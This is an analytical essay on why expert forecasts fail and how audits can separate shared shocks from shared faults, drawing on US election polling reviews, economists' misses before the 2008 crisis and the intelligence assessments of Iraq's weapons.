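When groups have the same average squared error, the rule implies that the one that disagrees more will have the more accurate average. But bringing in people with different views often raises that error, so more disagreement doesn't always make the average more accurate. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, the average forecast was further off when the forecasts were more spread out. How far ahead the forecasters were looking affected both the spread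 and the error, so a wide spread is a warning that a question is hard.

The calculation so far assumes that the forecasters are unbiased. If they all have the same bias at every event, averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce it, and Page's more general formula adds the square of the bias to the error variance. A constant bias is easier to fix than correlated errors, since a field that knows its forecasts are always 2 points too high can subtract 2.

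### Why one crisis can't separate shock from fault

A forecaster's error can be written as the sum of a common shock, a common fault and the forecaster's own noise. Averaging the field's forecasts removes most of the noise and leaves the shock plus the fault. After one crisis, the auditor has only an estimate of that sum, such as a miss of 5.4 points. A shock of 5.4 and no fault fits the evidence as well as a shock of 1 and a fault of 4.4. Collecting more forecasts of the same crisis makes the estimate more precise but doesn't separate the shock from the fault.

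A high correlation between forecasters' errors doesn't by itself show that they were at fault. If forecasters had all the available information and used it perfectly, they would publish identical forecasts and share every error, so r would be 1.

One remedy is to average the errors over many separate events. Shocks push forecasts too high in some years and too low in others, while a constant fault always pushes the same way. If shocks typically move the field's average by 3 points and a fault adds 1 point, a single year won't reveal the fault. Over 36 years, the shocks' contribution to the average miss shrinks to about 0.5 points (3 divided by the square root of 36), and the fault begins to stand out. Thirty countries' recessions in 2008 would not count as separate events. Averaging can also miss a fault that matters only in unusual conditions, such as a model's lack of a banking sector,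 because the fault can have no effect on forecasts for decades.

Another remedy is to compare forecasters who faced the same shock with different methods. If those who used a suspect model missed by 5 points and everyone else missed by 2, an unforeseeable shock can't explain the 3-point difference. The comparison of central banks' errors in the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 does this. Such comparisons can't detect other faults that both groups share, because subtracting one group's error from the other's removes those faults' effects along with the shock's.

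The auditor can also rebuild the forecast using only information that existed at the time. If the rebuilt forecast is more accurate, the field could have avoided the difference in error, provided the rebuilt method also does well on events the auditor did not use to choose it.

### How many events a test needs

To tell whether a field's typical error fell after it reformed its methods, an auditor needs far more events than most fields have. For errors that follow a bell curve, the natural logarithm of the typical error, estimated from k events, has a standard error of about 1/√(2k). The change in that logarithm, estimated from k events before the reform and k events after it, has a standard error of about 1/√k.

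Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a change where there was none and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both standards, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. A 30 percent cut in typical error lowers its logarithm by 0.357, so k has to be about (2.8/0.357)², or 62. **The test therefore requires about 60 independent events before the reform and 60 after it.** Detecting a halving of the error would take about 16 on each side, and detecting a 10 percent cut would take about 700.

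US presidential elections come every four years, so 60 of them take 240 years. Counting each state's result as an event doesn't help much, because the formula for forecasters also applies to events. If polling errors in the 50 states correlate at 0.6, the states provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent elections. Running the old and new methods on the same events is more practical, because both then face the same shocks and the comparison needs fewer events.

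### Election polls: an audit, a reform and a larger miss

US election polls are a good real example because the profession audits itself after every presidential election. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, commissioned reviews of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 polls. These reviews compare polls with the election result, so they work as audits of forecasts, although pollsters often object that a poll measures opinion on the day and doesn't predict anything.

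The reviews compare the gap between the two main candidates in each poll with the gap in the vote. The absolute error is the size of the miss. The signed error also shows its direction, and a positive number means the poll was too favorable to the Democrat. Misses in opposite directions cancel in the average signed error but not in the average absolute error, so the ratio of the two is a rough guide to how much of the error was shared. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) recalculated both errors back to 2000 with a single method. The table gives their figures for state polls of the presidential race in the last two weeks of each campaign, in percentage points, with the ratio added.

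| Election | Average signed error | Average absolute error | Ratio (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −1.7 | 4.7 | 0.36 |
| 2004 | +1.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 2008 | +0.2 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| 2012 | −1.9 | 3.2 | 0.59 |
| 2016 | +3.3 | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| 2020 | +4.0 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | +2.6 | 3.0 | 0.87 |

In 2016 the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936, but state polls underestimated Trump in the Upper Midwest, where he narrowly won three states that decided the election. Kennedy and colleagues found good evidence for two main causes. Many voters decided in the last week and heavily favored Trump, and many pollsters had not adjusted for education. College graduates answer polls more readily than other people, and in 2016 they were much more likely to vote for Clinton. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups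 more heavily.

Kennedy (2018), a journal article on the same review, reports that only 18 percent of the final Michigan polls had weighted by education, compared with 52 percent of the national ones. The omission had done little harm before. In 2012 the most and least educated voters had both favored the Democrat, so having too many of the most educated made up for having too few of the least educated. A long run of good results therefore couldn't reveal the fault. The director of the University of New Hampshire's poll said that it had never weighted by education and had consistently been the most accurate in the state.

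The reviewers could show that part of the error was avoidable because some pollsters had recorded their respondents' education and could recalculate their results with education weights. A New Hampshire poll had put Hillary Clinton 11 points ahead. With education weights it showed a tie, and she won the state by 0.4 points. The same adjustment cut her lead in a Michigan State University poll from 17 points to 10, but she lost Michigan by 0.2 points. Most of that poll's interviews took place before mid-October, so it also missed the late movement to Trump.

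Pollsters took the advice. Of the 317 state polls from the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign that disclosed their weighting, 92 percent accounted for education. But the shared error still grew, and by Pasek and colleagues' figures, the national polls' lean toward the Democrat rose from 1.0 points in 2016 to 3.7 in 2020. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Josh Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that the national polls had their largest error in 40 years.

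The 2020 polls might have missed by more without weighting by education, so their error doesn't show that the weighting failed. The fair test is to recompute the same polls without those weights. But the 2016 audit had clearly not found everything that could push the polls in the same direction.

Comparing polling methods helps when only some forecasters share a fault, but it did not help in 2020. Telephone polls, online polls, polls that drew names from voter lists and polls that dialed random numbers all overstated support for the Democrats. Clinton and colleagues ruled out late deciders, education weighting and several other possible causes. Their best remaining explanation was that people who refused to be polled differed from those who agreed, even within the same party. If the Republicans who answer are less loyal to Trump than those who hang up, a poll with the right share of Republicans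 will still underestimate his support. Testing this would require knowing how the people who refused had voted, so the reviewers said they could not identify the cause conclusively.

The 2024 polls did much better, with the smallest average absolute error in state presidential races since 1944. This doesn't show that the reforms worked, since the error of 3.0 points was only slightly below the 3.2 to 3.5 points of 2004, 2008 and 2012, before the reforms. The polls also underestimated the Republican for the third presidential election in a row, and almost all of the remaining error was in the same direction.

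Three polling errors in a row in the same direction are weaker evidence of a lasting lean than they seem. Kennedy and colleagues described the direction of the error as "tantamount to a coin flip" from one election to the next, and three coin flips come out the same a quarter of the time. The seven national polling errors since 2000 average only 0.3 points toward the Democrats. But the polls had almost no lean in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when Trump was not on the ballot, which fits a fault that appears only when he is. Nobody can test this until there have been enough presidential elections without him.

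Republican-affiliated polling firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024. Pasek and colleagues suspect that this was because these firms tend to publish results that favor Republicans, rather than because they had better methods. That tendency makes them more accurate whenever the other polls lean toward the Democrats. In 2022 the other polls did not, and the advantage disappeared.

The polls also agreed with one another more than before. In the battleground states, a poll's typical distance from its state's average fell from 3.5 points in 2016 and 3.3 in 2020 to 2.3 in 2024. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding, in which pollsters adjust their results to match other polls, and found no sign of it. They think the polls converged because more firms had adopted the same methods, such as weighting by party or by how people said they had voted last time.

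The evidence comes from running different methods on the same data. Of the 86 polling firms approached, 24 shared their raw data. Unweighted, these samples overstated the Democrats by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weighting cut this to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote cut it to 3.4. Weighting also brought the samples closer to one another. But pollsters who all weight to the last election can all be wrong about the next one. Most surveys assumed that turnout in 2024 would be distributed much as in 2020, but it rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

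## Finding the cause: economics and the 2008 crisis

Economists have more failures to study than pollsters do, because every country has its own recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts of yearly growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts are consensus averages published by the firm Consensus Economics, and the official ones come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12 percent. The table shows how many of those recessions forecasters predicted, counting forecasts of a fall of any size.

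| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen by the consensus (of 153) | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) | Consensus false alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recessions, consensus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.0 |
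| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.4 |

Private and official forecasters did almost equally badly, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9. Two forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.9 give about as much information as 1.05 independent ones, so a government learned very little by checking the IMF's forecast against the private consensus.

The forecasts made before the 2008 crisis fit this pattern. In January 2008 the consensus was that the US economy would grow by about 3 percent in 2009, but it shrank by 2.8 percent. Germany's shrank by 5.6 percent, Japan's by 5.5 and Britain's by 4.3. These figures compare whole years, while the New York Fed's miss of 2008 looks larger because its figure runs from the end of one year to the end of the next. Ahir and Loungani (2014) counted 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, and the consensus had predicted none of them by September of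 the year before.

The table makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because its years were chosen by their outcome. Suppose an economist sees a 30 percent chance that output will fall by 3 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent. The average is growth of 1.2 percent, so the published forecast shows no recession even though the economist is worried about one. But forecasters have missed recessions for decades. After studying the 1990s, Loungani called the record of failure "virtually unblemished", and forecasters did no better in the next decade.

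One way to test forecasters without hindsight is to check whether their revisions are predictable. A forecaster who expects to cut a forecast again next month should make the whole cut now. An and colleagues found that when the consensus moved by 1 point between October and April, it tended to move another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October, which means forecasters were slow to absorb news. In recession years this pattern was too weak to detect, so slowness is probably not the main reason they missed recessions.

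### Who investigated, and what they could see

The British Academy's answer to the Queen came from a single lunchtime forum in June 2009. The 33 participants included serving members of the Bank of England's interest rate committee and the head of the Treasury, so some were discussing their own institutions' performance. They collected no forecasts. Besides the failure of imagination, Besley and Hennessy described a division of labor in which many people checked separate parts of the financial system, including a reported 4,000 risk managers at one large bank, but nobody was responsible for the whole.

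Samuel Brittan, a *Financial Times* columnist whom the Academy had listed as a participant, disowned the letter. In *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs* (2009), he wrote that it only purported to summarize the participants' views. Other economists sent the Queen rival answers. Hodgson organized one because he thought the Academy's was inadequate, as he explains in *Letter to the Queen* (2009). Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) blamed a profession that had grown "increasingly arrogant, narrow, and closed minded".

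Eight academics wrote the harshest of the early verdicts after a week of discussion at a workshop in 2008. In *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics*, Colander, Föllmer and colleagues (2009) argued that economists had spent three decades on models that left out the causes of crises. The eight knew the models well, but they scored no forecasts and interviewed nobody, and some of their claims about motives are guesses. They reasoned that the people who built financial models were extremely bright and so were unlikely to have missed how fragile the models were. They concluded that the builders probably did not consider it their job to warn the public.

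*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, rests on much better evidence. The office is part of the IMF but independent of its management. Its evaluators read internal and confidential documents from 2004 to 2007 and interviewed staff, board members and national officials. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the risks that led to the crisis and told its members about them, because they thought it unfair to judge the IMF on whether it had predicted the crisis itself. They used hindsight because their aim was to learn lessons, not to hold people to account.

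The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF had mostly reassured its members before the crisis. IMF economists forecast strong world growth in April 2007 and raised their forecast that July. They praised the light regulation of American finance and urged Germany and Canada to make their banks more innovative and profitable. In early 2007 an internal task force held up the IMF's work on Iceland as an example of good analysis. The assets of Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and the banks collapsed in 2008.

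The evaluators blamed much of this on groupthink, in which a close-knit group of similar people leaves its basic premises unquestioned. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises did not happen in rich countries. The evaluators also suspected "intellectual capture", meaning that staff deferred to the officials they were supposed to assess. Staff were sometimes in awe of the large teams of economists at the biggest central banks, which also had better data. The evaluators found that the organization discouraged dissent. Several senior staff told them that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional view that proved wrong.

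Groupthink and fear of speaking up are partly competing explanations, because staff who sincerely believed that banks were sound had no doubts to suppress. The IMF's confidential briefings to its board were about as optimistic as its public reports, which suggests that most staff believed what they published. The interviews are weaker evidence because they took place after the crisis, when it was more comfortable for staff to say they had been afraid to speak up than to admit they had missed the problem.

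### Models without banks

Colander and colleagues blamed the models. Economists can use a model to predict only those effects of falling house prices that the model includes. Many models of the time represented all households by a single typical one with correct expectations about the future. An economy with one household has no lenders and borrowers, so nobody can default and no bank can fail. The main model in IMF policy discussions, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, included money and asset markets only in a rudimentary way.

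In such a model, falling house prices affect the economy almost only by making people feel poorer and spend less. An economist could therefore foresee the fall in house prices and still forecast a mild slowdown. The IMF's economists did roughly this. They repeatedly worried about high house prices but looked almost only at the effect on spending, and in April 2006 they wrote that a slower housing market would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector. Olivier Blanchard, the IMF's chief economist after the crisis broke, admitted that until recently he had thought finance mattered little for booms and recessions.

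Ahir and Loungani's work on rich countries from 1989 to 2008 supports this explanation. For most recessions, the consensus forecast was close to the outcome by December of the recession year. For recessions that came with a banking crisis, forecasters started cutting their forecasts earlier but still greatly underestimated the damage in December.

After the crises of the 1990s, IMF staff built an exercise to look for weaknesses in emerging economies, such as heavy foreign debt. Using data from September 2007, it rated as vulnerable every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program. That alone does not prove much, because a long enough list would include every future borrower. The exercise left out rich countries, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. In 2009, staff applied a new version to rich countries, using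 figures available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. But they had designed that version after the crisis, so the result is a much weaker test of the method than a new crisis would be.

Leaving banks out of models can't explain the longer record of forecasting failures, though. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, they found that forecasters had missed the rest just as badly. Forecasters had also missed strong booms. Examining the banks did not guarantee the right answer either. An IMF team that examined Britain's financial system in 2006 noted its growing reliance on borrowing from other institutions and on risky mortgages, but still called Britain's banking system one of the strongest in the rich world.

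### Staying near the consensus

Another explanation is that forecasters were protecting their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can have good reason to copy one another's investments and ignore what they know themselves, if they care about how employers judge them. The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Here it is with made-up numbers:

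1. Ana and Ben each have an even chance of being a good forecaster or a poor one, and nobody knows which they are. A recession and growth are equally likely.
2. Good forecasters read the evidence in the same way. They are right 80 percent of the time, and when they are wrong, they are wrong together. Poor forecasters might as well toss a coin.
3. Ana publishes first and forecasts growth. Ben's own evidence points to a recession.
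4. Employers will later compare both forecasts with the outcome and work out the chance that Ben is good.

If employers take Ben's forecast as his honest reading of the evidence, they will reach these estimates:

| Ben's forecast | Chance that Ben is good if he was right | Chance that Ben is good if he was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ana's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from Ana's | 53% | 13% |

Ben looks better if he agrees with Ana, whether or not the recession comes, because two good forecasters would have agreed. Being wrong alone is by far the worst result. Employers may realize that Ben is copying, in which case they learn nothing from his agreement and leave his rating at 50 percent. He still does better to copy. If he dissents, he has an even chance of being right, so his expected rating is the average of 53 and 13, or 33 percent. A third forecaster who sees Ana and Ben agree has the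 same reason to join them, so fifty forecasters can agree on the basis of one forecaster's evidence.

Nobody in this example is foolish or dishonest about their ability, and the employers' suspicion of Ben is correct on average. Forecasters can also herd without caring about their careers. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) review research on informational cascades, in which people copy others because they assume the others know something.

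The IMF interviews fit the theory closely, since staff said they faced no penalty for sharing a conventional error but might lose their careers for being wrong alone. The same IMF unit covered Ireland and Britain, which had similar housing booms, and it raised dangers with Ireland that it did not discuss with Britain. Its staff had the same training and tools in both cases, so pressure or deference is a likely reason for the difference. The evidence is mixed, because another IMF team judged Ireland's financial outlook positive in 2006.

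The evaluators found no overt American pressure on the IMF's reports about the United States, though officials from some other large countries pushed staff to soften criticism. Biagio Bossone, who had worked on the evaluation, argued in a VoxEU column that American influence was subtler and had shaped how IMF economists thought. The United States also repeatedly refused the IMF's requests to examine its financial system.

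The high correlation between forecasters' errors could come from herding or from honest forecasters relying on the same poor evidence. Forecasters also missed booms, which a special fear of predicting recessions can't explain. An and colleagues thought this pointed more to a lack of information than to a lack of incentive. A stronger test would compare the same people's named and anonymous forecasts.

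### Whether anyone could have forecast the crisis

Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, defended economists in *The Economist* in August 2009. He argued from the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that an asset's price already reflects all available information. If economists had a formula that reliably predicted a crash a week ahead, investors would sell as soon as they saw the prediction, so prices would fall at once and the formula would stop working. The hypothesis therefore implies that economists will fail to predict sudden crashes, however good their models are. The IMF's evaluators partly agreed, calling crises and their triggers "inherently unpredictable".

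Lucas's argument is strong for the timing of sudden falls in asset prices, but growth is not an asset price. Once a crash has happened, everyone can see it, and his argument gives no reason why economists could not then work out its effect on output. Yet in April of the recession year, the consensus growth forecast was still 2 points too high on average.

The argument that crashes are unpredictable also doesn't justify the reassurance economists offered. If a crash can come at any time without warning, forecasters should always allow for one. But in July 2008, two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, IMF staff told the board that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased.

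Raghuram Rajan's warning is a good test of what economists could have known. In August 2005 Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. He said that investment managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that stayed hidden in good times, and that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another and a full-blown crisis could follow. That is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008.

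Rajan's speech shows that an economist with public information could have described the crisis and planned for it. But he gave no date and called such a downturn a low-probability event, so the speech is not evidence that anyone could have forecast the crisis. The IMF only put the speech on its website and did not change its main reports. Some staff told the evaluators that colleagues had thought the danger too unlikely, and others said colleagues had resented Rajan for taking the lead on finance.

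Others gave warnings inside the IMF, including a board member who said in the spring of 2005 that the good times were "the calm before the storm". The evaluators also list warnings from outside the IMF, but they chose them because they had come true. That makes one failed warning especially informative. For years the IMF told the United States and everyone else that US trade and borrowing imbalances could cause the dollar to collapse. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety. IMF economists were evidently able to warn a powerful member country about a danger that their models included.

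On this evidence, Lucas is probably right that nobody could have known the date of the crisis. But economists were at fault for their shared confidence that banks would survive a fall in house prices. Missing models explain that confidence better than fear does, though fear probably helped keep people like Rajan from being heard. None of this explains why economists also miss ordinary recessions, and no audit of 2008 was meant to explain that.

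### What the auditors recommended

The British Academy proposed that government departments, the Bank of England and the financial regulator develop a shared ability to scan the horizon for risks. Besley and Hennessy (2010) took up the idea in *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*, a further letter to the Queen. Colander and colleagues wanted economists to adopt an ethical code requiring them to explain the limits of their models. They also wanted regulators to consult several models at once, study how banks are connected and look for signs of bubbles.

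The IMF Independent Evaluation Office grouped its advice under five aims:

- **Invite dissent.** Bring in outside analysts regularly, hire more people with experience of financial markets, and set up a unit to study unlikely disasters.
- **Protect candor.** Support staff whose well-founded analysis displeases a government, and consider publishing their reports without the board's endorsement.
- **Connect finance with the rest of the economy.** Examine the 25 most important financial centers more often than the planned five years, and test banks against harsher shocks.
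- **Make departments work together.** Hold named managers responsible for combining their findings.
- **Give one clear message.** Stress risks more often than benign scenarios, even at the cost of some error.

Earlier reviews had made many of the same points. A 1995 review found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and reviews in 1999, 2001 and 2005 asked for closer attention to finance. So the evaluators also asked the IMF to monitor whether its reforms worked.

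IMF staff broadly accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and said that colleagues had considered contrary views but wrongly judged that the mainstream view had better evidence. They also doubted that the evidence supported hiring a more varied staff. Most financial experts, of many backgrounds, had missed the crisis too, and the people who had seen it coming were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This is a fair objection to the hiring advice, although those few may have been lucky.

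Staff also complained that the evaluators had dismissed the lack of data. Regulators had refused to share figures on large banks, and nobody could tell whether new financial products were spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators replied, more convincingly, that in April 2008, without any additional access to data, IMF economists had estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion. Missing data would also have been a reason to say little about the banks, but the IMF had praised them.

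The sharpest disagreement was over whether to stress risks more often. Staff warned that this would encourage economists to list dangers routinely, and that governments would stop listening after enough false alarms. Several board members agreed. Neither side estimated how many false alarms would be worth one timely warning.

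## Finding the cause: intelligence agencies and Iraq's weapons

The US intelligence agencies put their judgments about Iraq into one document, whereas economists' forecasts before 2008 were spread across many institutions. In September 2002, during the debate over going to war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment the agencies produce together. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report. They had about three weeks to write it. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, dates the estimate to October 1 and its public version to October 4.

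In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies sorted their main conclusions by confidence. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, that it was continuing its weapons programs, and that US intelligence was failing to detect parts of them. They had moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to judge when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The table compares the main judgments with the recorded dissents and the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

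| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Recorded dissent | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its program around December 1998 | State Department's intelligence bureau: the evidence was inadequate | No sign of an attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Aluminum tubes | Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium | Energy Department and State Department's bureau: probably not | They were for artillery rockets |
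| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | None | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | None | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of production |
| Drones | Iraq probably intended them to spread biological agents | Air Force intelligence: mainly for reconnaissance | Not for biological weapons |
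| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN range limit of 150 kilometers | None | Correct |

The dissenting agencies were right on every point they disputed. Patricia Wald, a judge who served on the WMD Commission, pointed out that the Energy Department and the Air Force had the most expertise on the issues where they dissented. In *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006), she suggested that giving each agency one vote may have been a mistake. But the dissents were narrow. The State Department's bureau thought that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. The Energy Department rejected the main piece of nuclear evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. No agency dissented on chemical and biological weapons.

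### How the error spread

Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological factories came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. He gave German intelligence more than 100 reports, which reached American analysts in stages:

1. The Germans kept him to themselves. They told the Americans, wrongly, that he spoke no English and disliked Americans. One American met him and came away skeptical.
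2. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency received German summaries of what he had told them, summarized these again and passed them on without checking him.
3. The CIA's operations officers had the most experience in spotting fabricators, but they thought he was another agency's responsibility. Some assumed that the analysts could check him by seeing whether his information matched other evidence.
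4. The analysts trusted him because his stories matched what they already believed. Many did not realize that anyone was relying on them to check him.

Operations officers began to examine Curveball's record only in late 2002. Their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who relied on Curveball's stories in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The estimate and the speech also used a report from a second source, whom the agencies had identified as a fabricator, because nobody had withdrawn the report.

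Analysts also overestimated how many sources they had. The CIA director had hired a team of retired senior intelligence officers to review the agencies' work. Their third report, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), found that the CIA had too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts saw corroboration where there was none. If one source lies in a hundred reports, the errors in those reports correlate at almost 1, so together they are worth about as much as one report.

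Curveball's false reports on biological weapons also appear to have led analysts of chemical weapons to raise their own estimates and become more certain of them. This was understandable, since a government that is secretly making one banned weapon is more likely to be making others. But the judgments on different weapons then supported one another while relying partly on the same source.

Analysts also based new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the Senate committee called "layering." Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that Iraq kept its weapons experts, 80 percent sure that, if so, it resumed production, and 80 percent sure that, if it did, it now has a stockpile. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. An analyst who treats the first two judgments as facts will report an 80 percent chance of a stockpile.

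The October estimate made this mistake more likely. Kerr and colleagues found that its drafters had mostly compiled judgments from earlier documents, and that much of the underlying information dated from before late 1998, when UN inspectors left Iraq. Three people drafted separate sections, which made it nearly impossible to apply one standard of evidence. Wald counted 40 caveats in the classified estimate, 15 of which were left out of the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", and the public version omits "We judge that".

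### Treating missing evidence as support

The agencies knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and after the 1991 Gulf War, so they expected to see only part of whatever was there. By 2002 this expectation had made their theory almost impossible to disprove. When satellite photographs seemed to contradict one of Curveball's main claims, analysts set them aside as evidence of Iraqi deception. In a memo, the CIA took "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile factories were well hidden.

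The aluminum tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story. Most agencies also thought it suspicious that Iraq had bought the tubes through intermediaries. But UN sanctions banned Iraq from importing such tubes even for ordinary weapons, so it would have needed intermediaries whatever the tubes were for.

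Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks that a search would miss them 70 percent of the time. If there are no weapons, every search will find nothing. After five independent searches that find nothing, the analyst should be only 40 percent sure. If Iraq hides things so well that a search would miss them 95 percent of the time, the analyst should still be 76 percent sure. Believing that Iraq hid weapons well was therefore a reason to give empty searches little weight, but not a reason to count them as evidence that the weapons existed.

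Intelligence officers also gathered evidence in a way that favored the theory. In early 2002, the CIA asked its agents around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons programs. Officers seldom asked well-placed sources what they had *not* seen, and reports of seeing nothing rarely reached finished documents. Analysts thought activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, but the apparent increase was probably due in part to satellites photographing the sites more often.

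### The four inquiries

According to BASIC, a security think tank, two British parliamentary committees reviewed the evidence early on and concluded that it was too soon to say whether the intelligence was false, since the weapons might still turn up. Four later inquiries had at least some of the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

| Inquiry | Who conducted it | What they examined | Main explanations |
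|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee (July 2004) | US senators | Prewar assessments, with policymakers' statements left to a second investigation | Groupthink and layering |
| Butler review (July 2004) | A committee set up by the British government | Gaps between British intelligence and the findings in Iraq, including the public dossier | A collective misjudgment, with warnings dropped from the dossier |
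| Kerr group (third report, July 2004) | Retired US intelligence officers under contract to the CIA director | Finished intelligence and the reports behind it | Old information, untested assumptions, and weapons experts working apart from experts on Iraq |
| WMD Commission (March 2005) | A bipartisan panel appointed by the president | The agencies' work on Iraq, Libya, Afghanistan and other cases, but not policymakers' use of it | Poor collection, failure to check sources, and assumptions that analysts stopped questioning |

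The WMD Commission, often called Robb–Silberman after its chairmen, said it had unfettered access. Its members read the president's daily briefs on Iraq's weapons and interviewed hundreds of officials. Outsiders could check very little of this work. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, requested the October estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

The inquiries agreed on a great deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. The commission drew on the Butler and Senate reports, and its evaluation of the evidence largely repeated the Senate committee's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. Some members also had ties to what they were investigating. Kerr's team knew the work from the inside but were judging former colleagues, and the senators had voted on the war.

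None of the US inquiries settled whether political pressure had shaped the estimate. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had, but conceded that the atmosphere did not encourage skepticism. When a Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr that the staff could find nobody who admitted to feeling pressure, Kerr replied that people who had felt it might know better than to talk to them.

One admission does point to pressure. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department had backed the nuclear judgment because it "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny it. This resembles a forecaster copying a colleague to avoid the consequences of being wrong alone. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the council that produces the estimates, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the commission's question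 to analysts, whether they had changed their wording under pressure, was too narrow.

### Jervis's criticism

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had earlier reviewed the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, thought that the inquiries had repeated some of the analysts' own mistakes. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, found it implausible that the inquiries would have written the same reports if the weapons had turned up, although they claimed to be criticizing the analysts' methods and not merely the wrong answer. He was hardest on the Senate committee, which he accused of almost always treating an inference as reasonable only if it had proved correct.

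Jervis also thought the inquiries made too few comparisons. The Senate committee blamed groupthink, but many of the Iraq analysts worked mostly alone, and others belonged to large groups whose members kept changing. If groupthink only means that most people agreed, Jervis suspected that agreement was just as common when the agencies were right. To show that groupthink caused the failure, the committee would have had to examine successes as well.

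Jervis also used comparisons to test the charge of political pressure. Intelligence services in some countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau and Air Force intelligence dissented, although they belonged to the two departments most involved in making policy. The agencies also refused to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, even though the White House pressed hard for evidence of it. Jervis concluded that pressure had encouraged excessive certainty and discouraged second thoughts but had not created the belief in the weapons.

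Jervis himself thought analysts believed Iraq had banned weapons because the idea was very plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had the money and experts to make more, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. This background shaped how analysts read each new report. He wrote that if intercepted orders to clear traces of banned weapons from military bases had come from Canada, people would have drawn very different conclusions.

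Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. Iraqi scientists could not account for some anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. Nobody, including opponents of the war, had proposed anything close to this explanation.

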